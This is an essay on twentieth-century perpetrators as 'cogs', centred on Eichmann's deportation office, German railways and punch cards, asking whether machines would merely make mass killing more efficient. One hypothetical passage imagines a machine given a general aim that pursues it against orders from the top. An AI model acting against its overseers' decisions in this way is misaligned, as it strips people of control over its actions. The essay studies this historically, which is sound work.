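# Perpetrators as cogs in twentieth-century mass killing, and whether machines would only make the killing more efficient

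## The cog account and the argument from efficiency

The mass killings of the twentieth century required a great many people to carry them out. Leaders gave the orders, but clerks drew up lists, policemen made arrests and railwaymen ran trains, and most of these workers never decided that anyone should die. Historians, philosophers and defendants in court have often described such people as cogs, small parts of a machine that somebody else had started. One might infer that real machines could replace them, making the killing faster or cheaper but otherwise leaving it unchanged.

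In these debates, a perpetrator is anyone whose acts contributed to a mass killing, from the planner to the guard. A desk perpetrator is an official who contributed through paperwork, planning or orders but killed no one in person. The Soviet terror of 1937 and 1938 and the 1994 genocide in Rwanda both involved desk perpetrators and people who killed in person, but most of the argument about cogs grew out of the Holocaust.

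In the Holocaust, Nazi Germany, with its allies and local helpers, murdered about six million Jews, roughly two-thirds of those living in Europe, between 1941 and 1945. Persecution began when Hitler came to power in 1933, with laws that drove German Jews out of their professions and took away their citizenship. Systematic killing began after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, when police units and the SS, the Nazi party's own armed organisation, shot whole Jewish communities beside pits outside their towns. From December 1941 the Germans also killed Jews with gas at camps in occupied Poland. Trains brought victims there from as far away as France and Greece. Hunger, disease and abuse in ghettos and labour camps killed hundreds of thousands more. The regime also murdered very large numbers of Roma, disabled people and Soviet prisoners of war, who are not included in the six million.

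### Three claims in one image

The cog account is the view that most perpetrators did small, routine tasks, were replaceable, and did not need to hate the victims to do their work. Each of these three claims needs separate evidence.

One claim of the cog account is that labour was divided, so that each participant did a small part of a larger task. A clerk who copies names from a register onto a list kills nobody, and may have done the same work for the tax office the week before. Historians can check this claim fairly directly, because staff lists and timetables survive. The claim fits some perpetrators badly, since a man who stands at a pit and shoots people all day is doing the killing himself, even if others brought the victims there.

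Another is about replaceability, which means how easily an organiser can replace someone who refuses with someone who complies. Evidence on this is harder to find, because it concerns what would have happened if a particular person had refused. Replaceability also varies with the job and with the number of people who refuse. An organiser can probably replace one guard by the evening, but replacing a whole police battalion takes longer, and there may be no substitute for the one official who knows where everybody in a town lives.

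The remaining, psychological claim is that participants acted without hatred and without much thought. These are two different things, since a person can think hard about a task and do it inventively without feeling anything about the people it will harm.

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. A fanatic can hold a dull clerical job, and an indifferent man can be the only person who knows how to do his job. Documents showing that officials divided the work finely are therefore weak evidence of what those officials felt. The distinction matters because people have used the image of the cog both to explain the killing and to excuse it. The historian Raul Hilberg and the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman put administration at the centre of their accounts of the Holocaust, while Adolf Eichmann, whose trial Hannah Arendt reported, presented himself as a small official under orders.

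### Weber, Wiener and Anders

The image of the cog is older than the crimes. In *Max Weber on Social “Bureaucratization”*, the German sociologist Weber (1909) warned a conference in Vienna that rational calculation in large firms was turning every worker into a small cog, concerned only with becoming a bigger one. He granted that bureaucracy was as superior to older ways of administering as machine tools were to handwork, and he thought nobody could reverse the trend. He wanted to know how to protect some part of human life from it.

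Weber gives a fuller description in *Bureaucracy*, part of a treatise left unfinished at his death in 1920. It contains a counterpart to each of the cog account's three claims. The official carries out specialised tasks within a mechanism that he can normally neither start nor stop. When a post falls vacant, a successor fills it. The more fully an office develops, the more it shuts out "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements". To illustrate replaceability, Weber cited Bismarck, the long-serving German chancellor, who was surprised that his ministers carried on undisturbed after he resigned. Weber added that an occupying enemy need only change the top officials, and the rest will go on working.

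Weber was describing a pure type, based on ministries and business firms, that real offices resemble more or less closely. He also made qualifications that later users of the cog image tend to drop. The official is loyal to an impersonal purpose, which often takes on what Weber called an "ideological halo" from the state, the party or the community. So an official may feel no personal hatred and still believe in the work. Weber also did not think that a ruler who could replace officials one at a time could replace them all at once. If the whole apparatus stopped, he expected chaos that improvised substitutes would struggle to control.

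Norbert Wiener was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he wrote that when an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because whatever serves as an element in a machine is an element in the machine. He was replying to a French friar, Père Dubarle, who had imagined a machine that would govern a state by predicting how its population would behave. Wiener feared that one person or a small group would use such machines to increase their control over everybody else, though he did not expect the machines to take over by themselves.

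Günther Anders, a German philosopher, applied the same image to mass death. In June 1959 he wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot and by then a psychiatric patient, who felt intense guilt over his small part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders told him that modern technology lets others use us "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects we cannot see or imagine, and which we would not approve of if we could. He called this becoming guiltlessly guilty. Renic and Schwarz (2023) group Anders with Wiener as critics of dispassionate, systematic killing in *Crimes of Dispassion*.

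Anders's screw, though, is a cog that does harm because it does not know what it is part of. That may describe a factory hand or a junior clerk, but it cannot describe a guard who watched people die. The guard's thoughtlessness would have to be habit, or a decision not to dwell on what he saw. Eatherly's case also shows that a person with a working conscience can still do nothing to obstruct the killing, since his conscience troubled him only after the city was destroyed.

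### The argument in premises

Wiener and Anders both used the image as a warning. The efficiency argument starts from the same place and reaches a flatter conclusion. It is a reconstruction from parts that different authors supply, and in full it runs as follows:

1. The consciences of the people who took part stopped very little of the killing.
2. Machines could do the tasks that those people did.
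3. Conscience aside, people and machines differ only in how quickly, cheaply and reliably they do such tasks.
4. Therefore, replacing the people with machines would change only the efficiency of the killing.

The third premise usually goes unspoken, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Heller (2023) comes close to the opening premise in a defence of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Heller argues that critics compare these weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to anger, and that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists. But Heller is writing about lawful conduct in war, and predicts that machines will in time obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. That would change who dies, so it would be more than a gain in efficiency.

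The evidence for the premise about conscience is limited because it consists almost entirely of killings that went ahead. A plan that a leader dropped because he doubted his officials would carry it out leaves few traces, and one that he never dared to propose leaves none. Even where conscience saved nobody, organisers may have spent time and effort working around it, for instance with secrecy and euphemism.

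The unspoken premise looks even weaker. People fall ill, gossip, take bribes and worry about what will happen to them if their side loses the war. A policeman who sells the date of a round-up may save as many lives as one who reveals it out of pity. People also help the killing along by denouncing neighbours, searching for those in hiding and proposing measures that nobody ordered. If perpetrators often did this, the cog account is wrong about their state of mind, and a machine that carried out only its assigned task would leave out part of what drove the killing. Wiener also saw a problem with the machine. One that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, and one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have.

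Even if the premises hold, people can draw opposite lessons from the conclusion. Some may find it reassuring that nothing new would happen, because the human participants were never a safeguard and the victims would lose nothing if machines replaced them. Others may see the efficiency itself as the danger. Many people survived the Holocaust because the war ended before the killing reached them, and a faster method would have reached more of them. An easier method might also tempt a government to target more groups.

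The rival view is that rulers face a human check, a limit that comes from depending on other people, whatever those people's consciences are like. A ruler who needs thousands of helpers risks some of them refusing, delaying, warning the victims or leaking the plan. Arendt (1969) gave an early version of this view in *Reflections on Violence*. She distinguished power, which comes from people acting together and always needs numbers, from violence, which relies on implements and can, up to a point, do without numbers. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, she wrote, and once soldiers stop obeying, their weapons are useless to him. In the Hungarian Revolution the arms changed hands within hours. She could think of only one development that might change this, the robot soldier, which could conceivably let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

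Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took a similar position in a January 2026 text about how the model should behave. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, which advanced AI could make unnecessary. The company therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse. If designers can build machines that refuse, it is no longer safe to assume that machines could do the same tasks. However, the passage is about power grabs, and a government that turns on a minority may find its helpers more willing, since soldiers who would not fire on their own people might fire on people they regard as outsiders.

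A ruler's dependence on people also does not by itself give them power. Weber remarked that slaves had no power even though slave economies could not do without them. Arendt argued that the masters, who were always outnumbered, ruled because they stood together. The human check therefore works best when many of the people a ruler needs refuse at once, and each has some reason to expect that the others will.

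### Four measures of efficiency

"Only the efficiency would change" is a larger concession than it sounds, because efficiency can mean at least four things. The first is deaths per day, which measures the speed of the killing. The second is deaths per participant, which measures the labour it takes. The third is the share of the targeted group reached, which measures how close the killers come to their aim. The fourth is the number of people whose cooperation the killing requires, where a lower number is more efficient. This number can be smaller than the number of participants, because an operation may employ more people than it needs.

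An invented case shows how far the measures can diverge. A regime sets out to kill the 100,000 members of a minority. It can send out 2,000 men, who kill 2,000 people a day for 40 days, until the survivors escape abroad. It could lose 500 of these men without slowing down. Or it can use automated weapons with 50 operators, all of whom it needs. The weapons kill 500 people a day for 120 days before the survivors escape.

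| Measure | 2,000 men | Automated weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day | 2,000 | 500 |
| Deaths per participant | 40 | 1,200 |
| Share of the group reached | 80% | 60% |
| People whose cooperation the killing requires | 1,500 | 50 |

The weapons are slower and reach fewer victims, so a regime that trusted its army would have no reason to choose them. A regime that feared its army might, because it would no longer need 1,500 people. This is the change that worried Arendt, and under these definitions it counts as a gain in efficiency. Someone can therefore accept the efficiency argument's conclusion exactly as stated and still hold that machines would remove the main limit on a murderous government.

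The comparison is more complicated because people who refuse can be replaced. If one man in a hundred refuses, the regime loses 20 of its 2,000 men, but it has 500 to spare, so the killing would slow only if more than a quarter of them refused together. A single refusal among the 50 operators does damage at once. But the regime has to find only 50 willing people in the whole country, and it can choose them for their loyalty.

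The figure of 50 also depends on who counts as a participant. Engineers designed the weapons, and other people built them and collected the data they run on, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. If there were 5,000 such people and they count as participants, deaths per participant fall from 1,200 to about 12, well below the figure for the men with rifles. But the rifles also had makers, so a fair comparison counts the makers on both sides or on neither. Yet once the weapons exist and work without these 5,000 people, only the operators can still refuse to take part.

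## Adolf Eichmann and the defence of the small official

Adolf Eichmann ran the SS office that organised the deportation of Jews from Germany and much of occupied Europe to the ghettos and camps where most of them died. He fled to Argentina after the war. Israeli agents kidnapped him there in May 1960, three judges in Jerusalem convicted him in December 1961, and Israel hanged him the following year. He is the best-known person to have argued in his own defence that he was only a cog. The records of his case are unusually full because many of his office's letters survive and West German prosecutors later questioned its staff, including the typists.

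### One train from Düsseldorf

Eichmann ran office IV B 4 of the Reich Security Main Office, the SS headquarters that controlled the Gestapo, Germany's political police. He reported to Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, who reported to Reinhard Heydrich. *Malice in Action*, by the historian Yaacov Lozowick, describes the office's routine. The staff worked from 8.30 to 5, with an hour for lunch, in a grand Berlin building that had belonged to a Jewish welfare organisation. Most Nazi government departments had five or six people, but Eichmann had dozens, and they specialised. His deputy, Rolf Günther, managed deportations, and Franz Novak arranged the trains for them. Friedrich Suhr's group dealt with the legal position and property of Jews still in Germany. The office also drafted prohibitions that required Jews to hand in their bicycles, typewriters, skis and eventually vacuum cleaners,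 or face detention.

A deportation from Düsseldorf in April 1942 shows how the work fitted together. On 31 January Eichmann asked police offices across Germany for exact counts of the Jews in each category, such as foreigners and workers in the arms industry. The counts would determine how many trains and how much money each office received. On 4 March Novak dictated to a typist, Erika Schultz, the directives for deportations to Izbica, a small town near Lublin in occupied Poland. Eichmann signed the directives, which covered whom to deport, what the deportees could carry, who would guard and receive the train, and how to pay for it.

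Two days later he briefed police representatives in his office. The plan was to deport 55,000 people, and Düsseldorf would get one train. Trains that had brought Soviet prisoners of war to Germany would take Jews on the return journey. Each had room for 700 people and would carry 1,000. The local police would have six days' notice, and the Jews were to know nothing in advance.

In April, Novak's assistant, Richard Hartmann, telephoned Düsseldorf about the train and followed up on the 18th with a cable that Eichmann signed. On the 19th, Novak rang to say that Jews who worked in the arms industry could go too, if replacements were available. On the 21st, a non-Jewish mother complained that the police were about to deport her children, although the rules protected children of marriages like hers. Hartmann replied that the police should check her story, but that it was more important to stop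 such complaints from reaching other offices. He said the police could threaten anyone who tried to complain elsewhere. He wanted to hear the result, though not by urgent telegram. The train left the next morning with 941 people, including children of mixed marriages, and they did not return.

The deportees paid for the journey themselves. Suhr had circulated instructions in December for the police to make every Jew contribute at least a quarter of his or her assets to a special account. The state took the rest when the train crossed the border, because a decree removed the passengers' citizenship as they left the country.

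Nobody in Berlin touched any of the 941, and most of the tasks were small. Some of the workers were easy to replace. When an officer named Fritz Wöhrn broke off his dictation to curse the Jews, a stand-in typist was so shocked that she asked Günther to find somebody else, and he agreed. Her refusal seems to have had no effect on the office beyond the change of typist. Hartmann's telephone call fits the cog account less well. He had a day to find out whether the children were exempt, and he chose to worry about the complaint.

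### The defence and the judgment

Eichmann told the court that he had acted only on explicit instructions and had consulted his superiors whenever he had no exact precedent to follow. He described himself as little more than an official who prepared train timetables. The District Court of Jerusalem answered in *Attorney General v. Eichmann* (1961) that his main work was finding the Jews to fill the trains. The judges also noticed that he credited his subordinates with plenty of initiative but claimed none for himself.

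Part of the evidence against Eichmann came from his own police interrogation, in which he explained how one of his men in Paris or The Hague might send in a proposal. Eichmann's section wrote it up and sent it to his superiors, and a fortnight later it might return as a directive with Berlin's approval. Many of the orders he obeyed had therefore started as suggestions from below and crossed his desk on the way up. A former colleague testified that Eichmann was a complete bureaucrat who always wanted cover from above. The judges accepted this but saw no conflict between his caution and his power. He acted without asking when he already had cover; otherwise he drafted the order he wanted and took it to Müller.

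The most striking example came from Hungary in 1944, when Eichmann opposed Hitler's agreement to let several thousand Jews emigrate. The judges concluded that he could not bear to see them escape, and that he no longer treated even Hitler's decision as final. They wrote that he "was not a puppet in the hands of others" and placed him among those who pulled the strings.

The judges also ruled on how responsibility works in a crime with many participants. They treated the extermination as a single act that a large team had committed together. They held that anyone who knew of the plan and helped to advance it was guilty as a principal offender, just as two people who each forge half of a document are both forgers. It did not matter how near a participant stood to the killing. In general, they added, "the degree of responsibility increases as we draw further away from the man" who holds the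 weapon.

The judges meant distance up the chain of command. Erika Schultz was as far from the killing as Eichmann was, but the ruling does not make her guiltier than a camp guard. In another passage, which Time's *Israel Judgment Day* quoted, the judges made a similar point about function, saying that whoever delivers a victim to his death may be more responsible than the person who kills him. On this reasoning, replacing the man who holds the weapon with a machine would not reduce the guilt of those who sent the victims to it.

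### Why did you become a cog?

Hannah Arendt covered the trial for *The New Yorker*, and her articles became the book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). She rejected the defence that Eichmann was a mere cog, though readers often attribute that view to her. She gave her reasons most fully in a 1964 lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*.

Hannah Arendt began by conceding that anyone who describes how a political system works has to speak of people as cogs, because a bureaucracy assumes it can replace each of them without changing the system. From that point of view, the defendants who said that somebody else would have done the job were right. She even wrote that Hitler was the only irreplaceable man in Nazi Germany and that everybody else in public affairs was a cog.

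A court, however, tries a person, and asks whether he committed the crime and why. If he answers that the system did it and he was only a cog, the court asks, "And why, if you please, did you become a cog" or remain one? The court may consider the system as a circumstance, as it would a thief's poverty, but the system does not excuse the defendant. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt gave a similar answer to Eichmann's claim that almost anybody could have taken his place. Others might have done what he did, but he had actually done it. He also could not plead that he had merely obeyed, since "in politics obedience and support are the same".

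Arendt's argument therefore does not depend on the judges' finding that Eichmann had wide powers. It would hold even for an official with no discretion. But it concerns guilt and does not settle whether Eichmann was replaceable. If somebody else would have done the job, Eichmann was still guilty and the victims would still have died. The efficiency argument needs only the second point, which Arendt conceded for nearly everyone in the system. The evidence of Eichmann's initiative is a better reason to doubt that point, because a successor with the same orders might not have fought to keep a few thousand Hungarian Jews from leaving.

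Arendt's claim that Eichmann was thoughtless is a separate one about his psychology. She thought that he had no motive beyond his own advancement and "never realized what he was doing". She used the phrase "the banality of evil" to describe enormous crimes committed by a man without any corresponding wickedness, madness or conviction. She did not think he was stupid. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Arendt After Jerusalem*, explains that by thinking she meant the capacity to see things from another person's standpoint, and so to question oneself. Somebody who lacks that capacity can still be inventive, energetic and fully responsible for what he does. Arendt believed Eichmann was fully responsible, and she supported the death sentence.

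### The evidence against a mere functionary

Jacob Robinson, a lawyer who had helped to prosecute Eichmann, wrote the first long rebuttal. His book *And the Crooked Shall Be Made Straight* (1965) disputed in detail Arendt's facts and her portrayal of Eichmann. Robinson was hardly neutral, but the judges had already reached a similar view of Eichmann's powers from the documents.

Lozowick extends the argument to the whole department and finds initiative at several levels. Heydrich signed the September 1941 decree on how Jews must wear the yellow star, but Suhr's section prepared it, down to the rules on where to sew the badge and who could use public transport. Suhr also complained to the Foreign Ministry that the Jews of Liechtenstein, whom the Germans could not reach, were having too easy a life. In December 1942 Günther and Novak drafted a letter informing Himmler, the head of the SS, that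 deportations would have to stop for a month. Lozowick takes this as a decision that subordinates imposed on their chief. The letter is weaker evidence of initiative than the complaint about Liechtenstein, because the reason for the stop was a shortage of trains over Christmas, when soldiers would be travelling.

Eichmann's staff also knew what happened to the people they deported. Elisabeth Marx, who joined as a typist at eighteen, worked it out from lists of deaths at Auschwitz that repeatedly gave the same cause. When she went to Eichmann, upset about the murder of a half-Jewish child, he told her that she had to be tough. She remembered colleagues joking about a man who pulled teeth from dead Jews. In court, Eichmann admitted that the Jews he had sent to Izbica were destined for extermination, then said that this was true of only some of them.

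Survivors and colleagues described Wöhrn beating and insulting Jews, and he put on his uniform specially to visit Jewish institutions. Günther told a typist, "We don't hate the Jews. We despise them." Otto Hunsche, one of the office's lawyers, also beat Jews who worked in the building. While dictating a letter about the killing of some children, he burst out that nobody with children of his own could do such a thing to someone else's, but he then finished the letter. Another officer, Ernst Moes, disliked handling executions and put them off, though Lozowick thinks this made no difference to the result. Both cases support the efficiency argument's premise about conscience, because the men had scruples and the killing went on.

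Lozowick concludes that people who understood what they were doing and carried on cannot have been banal. This does not fully answer Arendt, who was describing a failure to imagine what the victims went through. Clerks who joked about dead people's teeth may have known every fact and still failed to imagine it. Lozowick is more convincing when he says that Arendt saw only the defendant pleading for his life, and never the officer who shouted at a Jew to face the wall before addressing him. But the testimony about cruelty is fuller for Wöhrn and Hunsche than for Eichmann, and it reveals little about what Novak felt as he arranged the trains. Some of the witnesses were also former staff, who had reason to blame the officers above them.

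David Cesarani's biography *Becoming Eichmann* (2006) attacked the idea that Eichmann had obeyed orders like a robot. Cesarani described a capable manager who grew into his part in genocide over years. Bettina Stangneth went further in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (published in German in 2011). She used papers Eichmann wrote in Argentina and the tapes and transcripts of his long conversations there with Willem Sassen, a former SS journalist, and a circle of Nazi exiles. Eichmann spoke to them as a committed enemy of the Jews. He said he would have been satisfied if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews an SS statistician had counted. Stangneth concludes that Eichmann played the dull official at his trial, and that Arendt, who knew the conversations only from excerpts in *Life* magazine, believed the act.

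The Argentine material is mixed. In the *Life* text, Eichmann also called himself a little cog in the machinery that carried out Germany's orders, so he did not invent the phrase for his judges, although he may already have been preparing a defence. He then said that the Jews would not have reached the butcher if he had not transported them, which seems inconsistent with being a replaceable cog. Sassen hoped to discredit the figure of six million and revive Nazism, so Eichmann had as much reason to sound fanatical in Buenos Aires as he had to sound harmless in Jerusalem. His actions in Hungary are better evidence than his statements in either place, because he had neither audience to please at the time.

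### A sound concept and a bad example

Some historians accept the criticism of Arendt's portrait of Eichmann but keep her idea of the banality of evil. Christopher Browning, known for a study of German reserve policemen who shot Jews in Poland, holds that the idea describes many perpetrators but not Eichmann. He thinks Eichmann could deceive Arendt partly because so many men were what he pretended to be. This distinction is reasonable, but it means the idea needs support from other cases. Showing that a perpetrator was an ordinary person is not enough, because Arendt claimed that such people could not think from anybody else's standpoint. As Luban points out, that would be hard to test.

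Luban defends more of the portrait. He argues that critics such as Cesarani have misread Arendt as describing a robot. In her account, Eichmann thought that a law-abiding man must not only obey the law but also make the will of the lawgiver, Hitler, his own. A man who believes this will constantly take the initiative and can still sincerely say that he is following orders. Without suggesting moral equivalence, Luban compares him with ambitious company managers who learn to carry out the boss's wishes before the boss expresses them. This kind of obedience is quite unlike the step-by-step compliance that the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied in his laboratory.

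Luban replies to the evidence from Argentina that Eichmann may have been a moral chameleon who took on the convictions of whatever company he was in, so there might be no true Eichmann to discover. This suggestion fits the contradictory sources, but it is hard to refute, because any sign of conviction can be explained as him adapting to his company. Luban also admits that something would be lost if Arendt was wrong. Arendt argued that a man like Eichmann could hardly have known he was doing wrong, and that the law was therefore not ready for him. That problem becomes less urgent if he was indoctrinated or cynical.

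This dispute matters less to the cog account than its length suggests. Stangneth describes Eichmann as a fanatic and Luban describes him as a chameleon, so they disagree about what drove him. But in both accounts he looked for ways to deport more people and did not wait for instructions.

### Could a machine have supplied the initiative?

A machine could have done much of the office's work, including the counts, the allocation of places on trains, the form letters, and the wall chart on which Günther tracked transports. Eichmann's own work would have been harder to automate. In October 1942 he chaired a meeting on people with one Jewish parent, whom the law partly protected. The officials proposed to offer them a choice between deportation and sterilisation. They expected most to choose sterilisation, which would then look voluntary and need no law. The plan was never carried out, but devising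 it meant guessing what frightened people would choose and how other ministries would react.

A machine that only followed fixed instructions would not have produced such a plan. In Hungary it would have let the emigrants go, because Hitler had permitted it. Replacing Eichmann with such a machine could therefore have saved some people instead of making the killing more efficient.

A machine given a general aim, such as deporting as many Jews as possible, and the freedom to choose its methods might have matched Eichmann's initiative. It might also have pursued that aim against an order from the top, as he did in Hungary. Its owner would then have gained that initiative but lost some control over the policy, which was Wiener's worry about machines that can learn.

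Human discretion in Eichmann's office also occasionally helped a victim. In 1943 friends of a Dutch law professor named Meyers raised money and found an SS man who could get their lawyer into the building. Günther agreed to keep Meyers and his family off the transports to the East, although Meyers was under 65, the age at which exemptions normally began. The Germans sent the family to the Theresienstadt ghetto instead, and they survived. A machine that applied the age limit would have deported them. But the judges noted that nearly all such appeals ended in death, and Eichmann and his staff were working to narrow the exemptions.

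Replacing all of IV B 4 would have removed only a few dozen people from a very large operation. The police in Düsseldorf would still have had to find the 941 and bring them to the station, and railwaymen would still have had to run the train.

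## Registries, punch cards and railways in the Holocaust

Eichmann's office owned no trains and relied on others for most of the names and addresses of the people it deported. The organisations it depended on had other work, which many had been doing for decades. The political scientist Raul Hilberg described their part in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961). His phrase "machinery of destruction" covered the civil service, the army, industry and the Nazi party. Tom Lawson points out in a 2004 review of the book that no single ministry ran Jewish policy, but almost every branch of government had officials who dealt with it.

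### Hilberg's steps

Hilberg divided the Holocaust into definition, expropriation, concentration and annihilation, with deportation connecting the last two. Officials first had to decide who was a Jew. A law of April 1933 forced most "non-Aryan" civil servants out of their jobs, and a few days later a regulation applied the term to anyone with a Jewish parent or grandparent. Germans then had to prove their ancestry, which made work for parish clerks, the courts that heard appeals and a new profession of family researchers. EHRI's *Raul Hilberg*, an entry in the catalogue of a European network of Holocaust archives, summarises the long interview in which Hilberg described all this to Claude Lanzmann, the French director of the documentary *Shoah* (1985).

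Expropriation involved a much wider public. Companies bought Jewish businesses cheaply, and many kept the old names for fear of losing customers. Tax offices collected special levies from Jews, the state took their pensions, and German families moved into flats that Jews had been forced to leave. In occupied Poland, German city and district administrators concentrated Jews in ghettos. They made Jewish councils run the ghettos and later help fill the deportation trains. *German Railways and the Holocaust*, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), explains that the Reich Security Main Office directed the deportations, the Transport Ministry arranged the trains, and the Foreign Office negotiated with Germany's allies for the handover of their Jews. SS and police units did most of the killing.

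Hilberg thought each agency treated its part as a practical problem. He told Lanzmann that the result emerged from "individual tiny solutions to individual tiny problems", and that this was as true of the railways as of the most extreme SS units. In his account, though, the officials were more active than cogs, because nobody had murdered a whole continent's Jews before and they had to invent procedures as they went along. He later added that orders would never have been enough without a will to carry them out.

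The historian Dan Michman (2017), in *Getting it Right, Getting it Wrong*, objects that Hilberg's steps are too neat. At a meeting in November 1938, Hermann Göring, who ran the regime's economic plan, called the "Jewish question" mainly an economic matter. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wanted Jews out of theatres and sleeping cars, and Heydrich wanted them out of Germany. They pursued these policies at the same time, and the policies sometimes conflicted. Hilberg's main evidence that ghettos were a planned stage is an order Heydrich issued in September 1939, which mentions them only in passing. The Germans deported Jews from western Europe without setting up ghettos there.

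Lawson describes newer research, much of it based on archives in the former Soviet Union, which found that local occupation officials pushed for murder for their own reasons. In Galicia, for example, they cited food shortages and wanted labour for road-building. Lawson thinks this fits Hilberg's scheme, because Hilberg believed that the bureaucracy radicalised itself from below as well as from above. Either way, the officials often chose the next step themselves, so the image of a cog doesn't fully describe them.

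### One train, four journeys

The railways fit the image of the cog better, since they served the SS almost exactly as they served everyone else. Eichmann's office ordered special trains through the Transport Ministry. A regional headquarters in Berlin coordinated the schedules, and the official there who handled ordinary passenger trains also approved the deportation trains. Local railway offices then wrote the detailed timetables.

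Hilberg went through one railway timetable, Order 587, line by line with Lanzmann. The Kraków office of the Eastern Railway issued it in September 1942 for a single train of fifty freight cars and two third-class carriages. *Raul Hilberg on Death Trains* traces the train's route. It took Jews from Sędziszów to Treblinka, where the SS killed nearly all of them within hours. It went on empty to Szydłowiec, took more people to Treblinka and then made the same trip again. After a fourth load, from Kozienice, it went to Częstochowa, where the Germans were emptying the ghetto, to wait for further orders. The timetable gives the hour at which the cars had to be empty and ready for reuse. Its only mark of secrecy is a note restricting it to internal use. It contains nothing about what happened at Szydłowiec, where hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, ran, hid or threw stones and bottles at the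 men who had come for them.

The railway charged its normal tariff for these journeys. Adults paid the third-class single fare of four pfennigs per kilometre, children under ten paid half, and those under four travelled free. Guards needed return tickets. Groups of 400 or more paid half price, so exaggerating the size of a small transport could save money. At full fare, 300 adults cost 12 marks per kilometre, while 400 at the group rate cost 8. The railway billed the Gestapo, often through the same travel agency that booked holidays, and could add a charge if the cars came back filthy or damaged. Nobody had set aside a budget for the killing, and the police paid from property they had taken from Jews, as they had in Düsseldorf.

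The historian Alfred Mierzejewski estimates that no more than 2,000 trains carried Jews to their deaths. In 1941 and 1942 the German railway ran about 30,000 trains a day, so fewer than one train in ten thousand was a deportation train. These trains had low priority and stood in sidings for hours or days while other traffic passed. Hilberg estimated that between 5 and 10 per cent of the passengers died on the way. The railway greatly increased the share of Europe's Jews that the killers could reach, and needed hardly any extra staff to do so. Shortages of locomotives and track delayed the deportations at times, but there is little sign that railwaymen delayed them for reasons of conscience.

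Some of these men later said they had not known what the trains were for. Walter Stier, who was responsible for special trains in occupied Poland, told Lanzmann that he had never been to Treblinka and did not know it meant extermination. He said he had stayed "glued to my desk" and was "strictly a bureaucrat", according to the extracts from *Shoah* in Facing History & Ourselves' *The "Special Trains"*. But Hans Prause, another railwayman, told Lanzmann that he had learned of the extermination in the railway canteen at Małkinia, the junction for Treblinka. According to EHRI's *Hans Prause*, he knew before the Germans destroyed the Warsaw ghetto in 1943, and colleagues in Hamburg were already asking him about the Jews at the end of 1942. He also remembered a canteen manager who had a few hundred Jews working on his farm and tried to save them from a round-up by letting them go into the forest.

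Prause's account is more believable than Stier's, because Prause gained nothing by admitting what he knew. It suggests that distance from a killing site did not keep railway staff ignorant for long. It also shows that employing people created a problem for the organisers even when nobody refused to take part, because people talked. If software had produced order 587, fewer railwaymen could have spread the news.

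### What the punch cards counted

Some clerical work was already partly automatic. In a census, a clerk punched one card for each person, and the position of each hole represented an answer, such as occupation or religion. A sorting machine passed the cards under metal brushes. When a brush met a hole, it closed an electric circuit, and the card dropped into the matching compartment. A tabulating machine then counted the sorted cards. Herman Hollerith, an American engineer, had developed the system for the United States census of 1890, and by the 1930s its German supplier, Dehomag, belonged to the American company IBM. Officials could learn from the resulting tables how many Jews lived in a city, but the police still needed a name and an address to arrest one of them.

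The German census of 1933 asked about religion. In the May 1939 census, every household also had to fill in a supplementary card about each person's grandparents and return it in a sealed envelope. The authorities promised to use the answers only for statistics and threatened severe penalties for false answers. Nicolai Zimmermann reports in *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung*, a study of these cards for the German Federal Archives, that 233,646 people counted as full Jews under the racial laws of 1935 and another 84,674 had one or two Jewish grandparents. The cards included names and addresses, which the statistical tables did not.

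Historians disagree about whether the Gestapo used data from the 1939 census. Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth raised the suspicion that it did in 1984. Jutta Wietog, with support from the German statistical office, examined the records and in 2001 described a possible route from the census to the local residents' registers and from there to the Gestapo. Exner (2002), in *Die Volkszählung von 1939 in Deutschland und Österreich*, reports that nobody has proved this route was used, partly because deportation lists do not normally record where their data came from.

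Zimmermann thinks it rather unlikely, because the information reached the registration offices only in April or May 1941. The mass deportations from Germany began that autumn, so the information could still have been used, but by then many of the addresses were out of date. The Gestapo also had a better source, because it could force Jewish communities to register their own members. In September 1939 the Jewish community in Vienna, which was under Eichmann's control, called people in by the first letter of their surnames and registered 65,822 of them over eleven days, without help from the census.

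In 2001, the American journalist Edwin Black claimed much more for the machines. On the website for his book *IBM and the Holocaust*, he writes that identifying Europe's Jews was such an enormous task that "it called for a computer", and that punch cards let Hitler "automate his persecution of the Jews". Saul Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, agrees that Black has documented IBM's eagerness for German business, and that punch-card data was probably used to compile the deportation lists in Germany and the territories it annexed.

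He is sceptical about the rest of Europe. The Germans counted Warsaw's Jews in October 1939 and had the results within two days, probably because they used punch-card machines. The figures helped them ration food and conscript labour. But when the deportations from Warsaw began in July 1942, policemen rounded up about 6,000 people a day and did not need an alphabetical list. In most of eastern Europe, where most of the victims lived, the Germans simply ordered Jews to report at a set place and time.

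Harold James, in *Corporate Guilt Exaggerated*, adds that the SS race office did not install the machine it had requested until 1943, when most of the Holocaust's victims were already dead. The SS did use punch cards to track concentration camp prisoners whom it exploited as workers. According to a Jewish Policy Center review of Black's book, people sent straight from the train to the gas chamber had no card because they would not live long enough to justify the expense. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum credited the machines in an exhibition label with helping the regime to find its victims "quickly and efficiently", but states in *Locating the Victims* that finding them "did not rely on modern technology".

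The second view is closer to the evidence, at least outside Germany. James notes that some large German companies used the machines to cut their clerical staff by as much as half. But the machines replaced clerks who added up totals, work that few people would have refused on grounds of conscience. People still had to take the forms from door to door, punch the cards and make the arrests.

### The Netherlands and France

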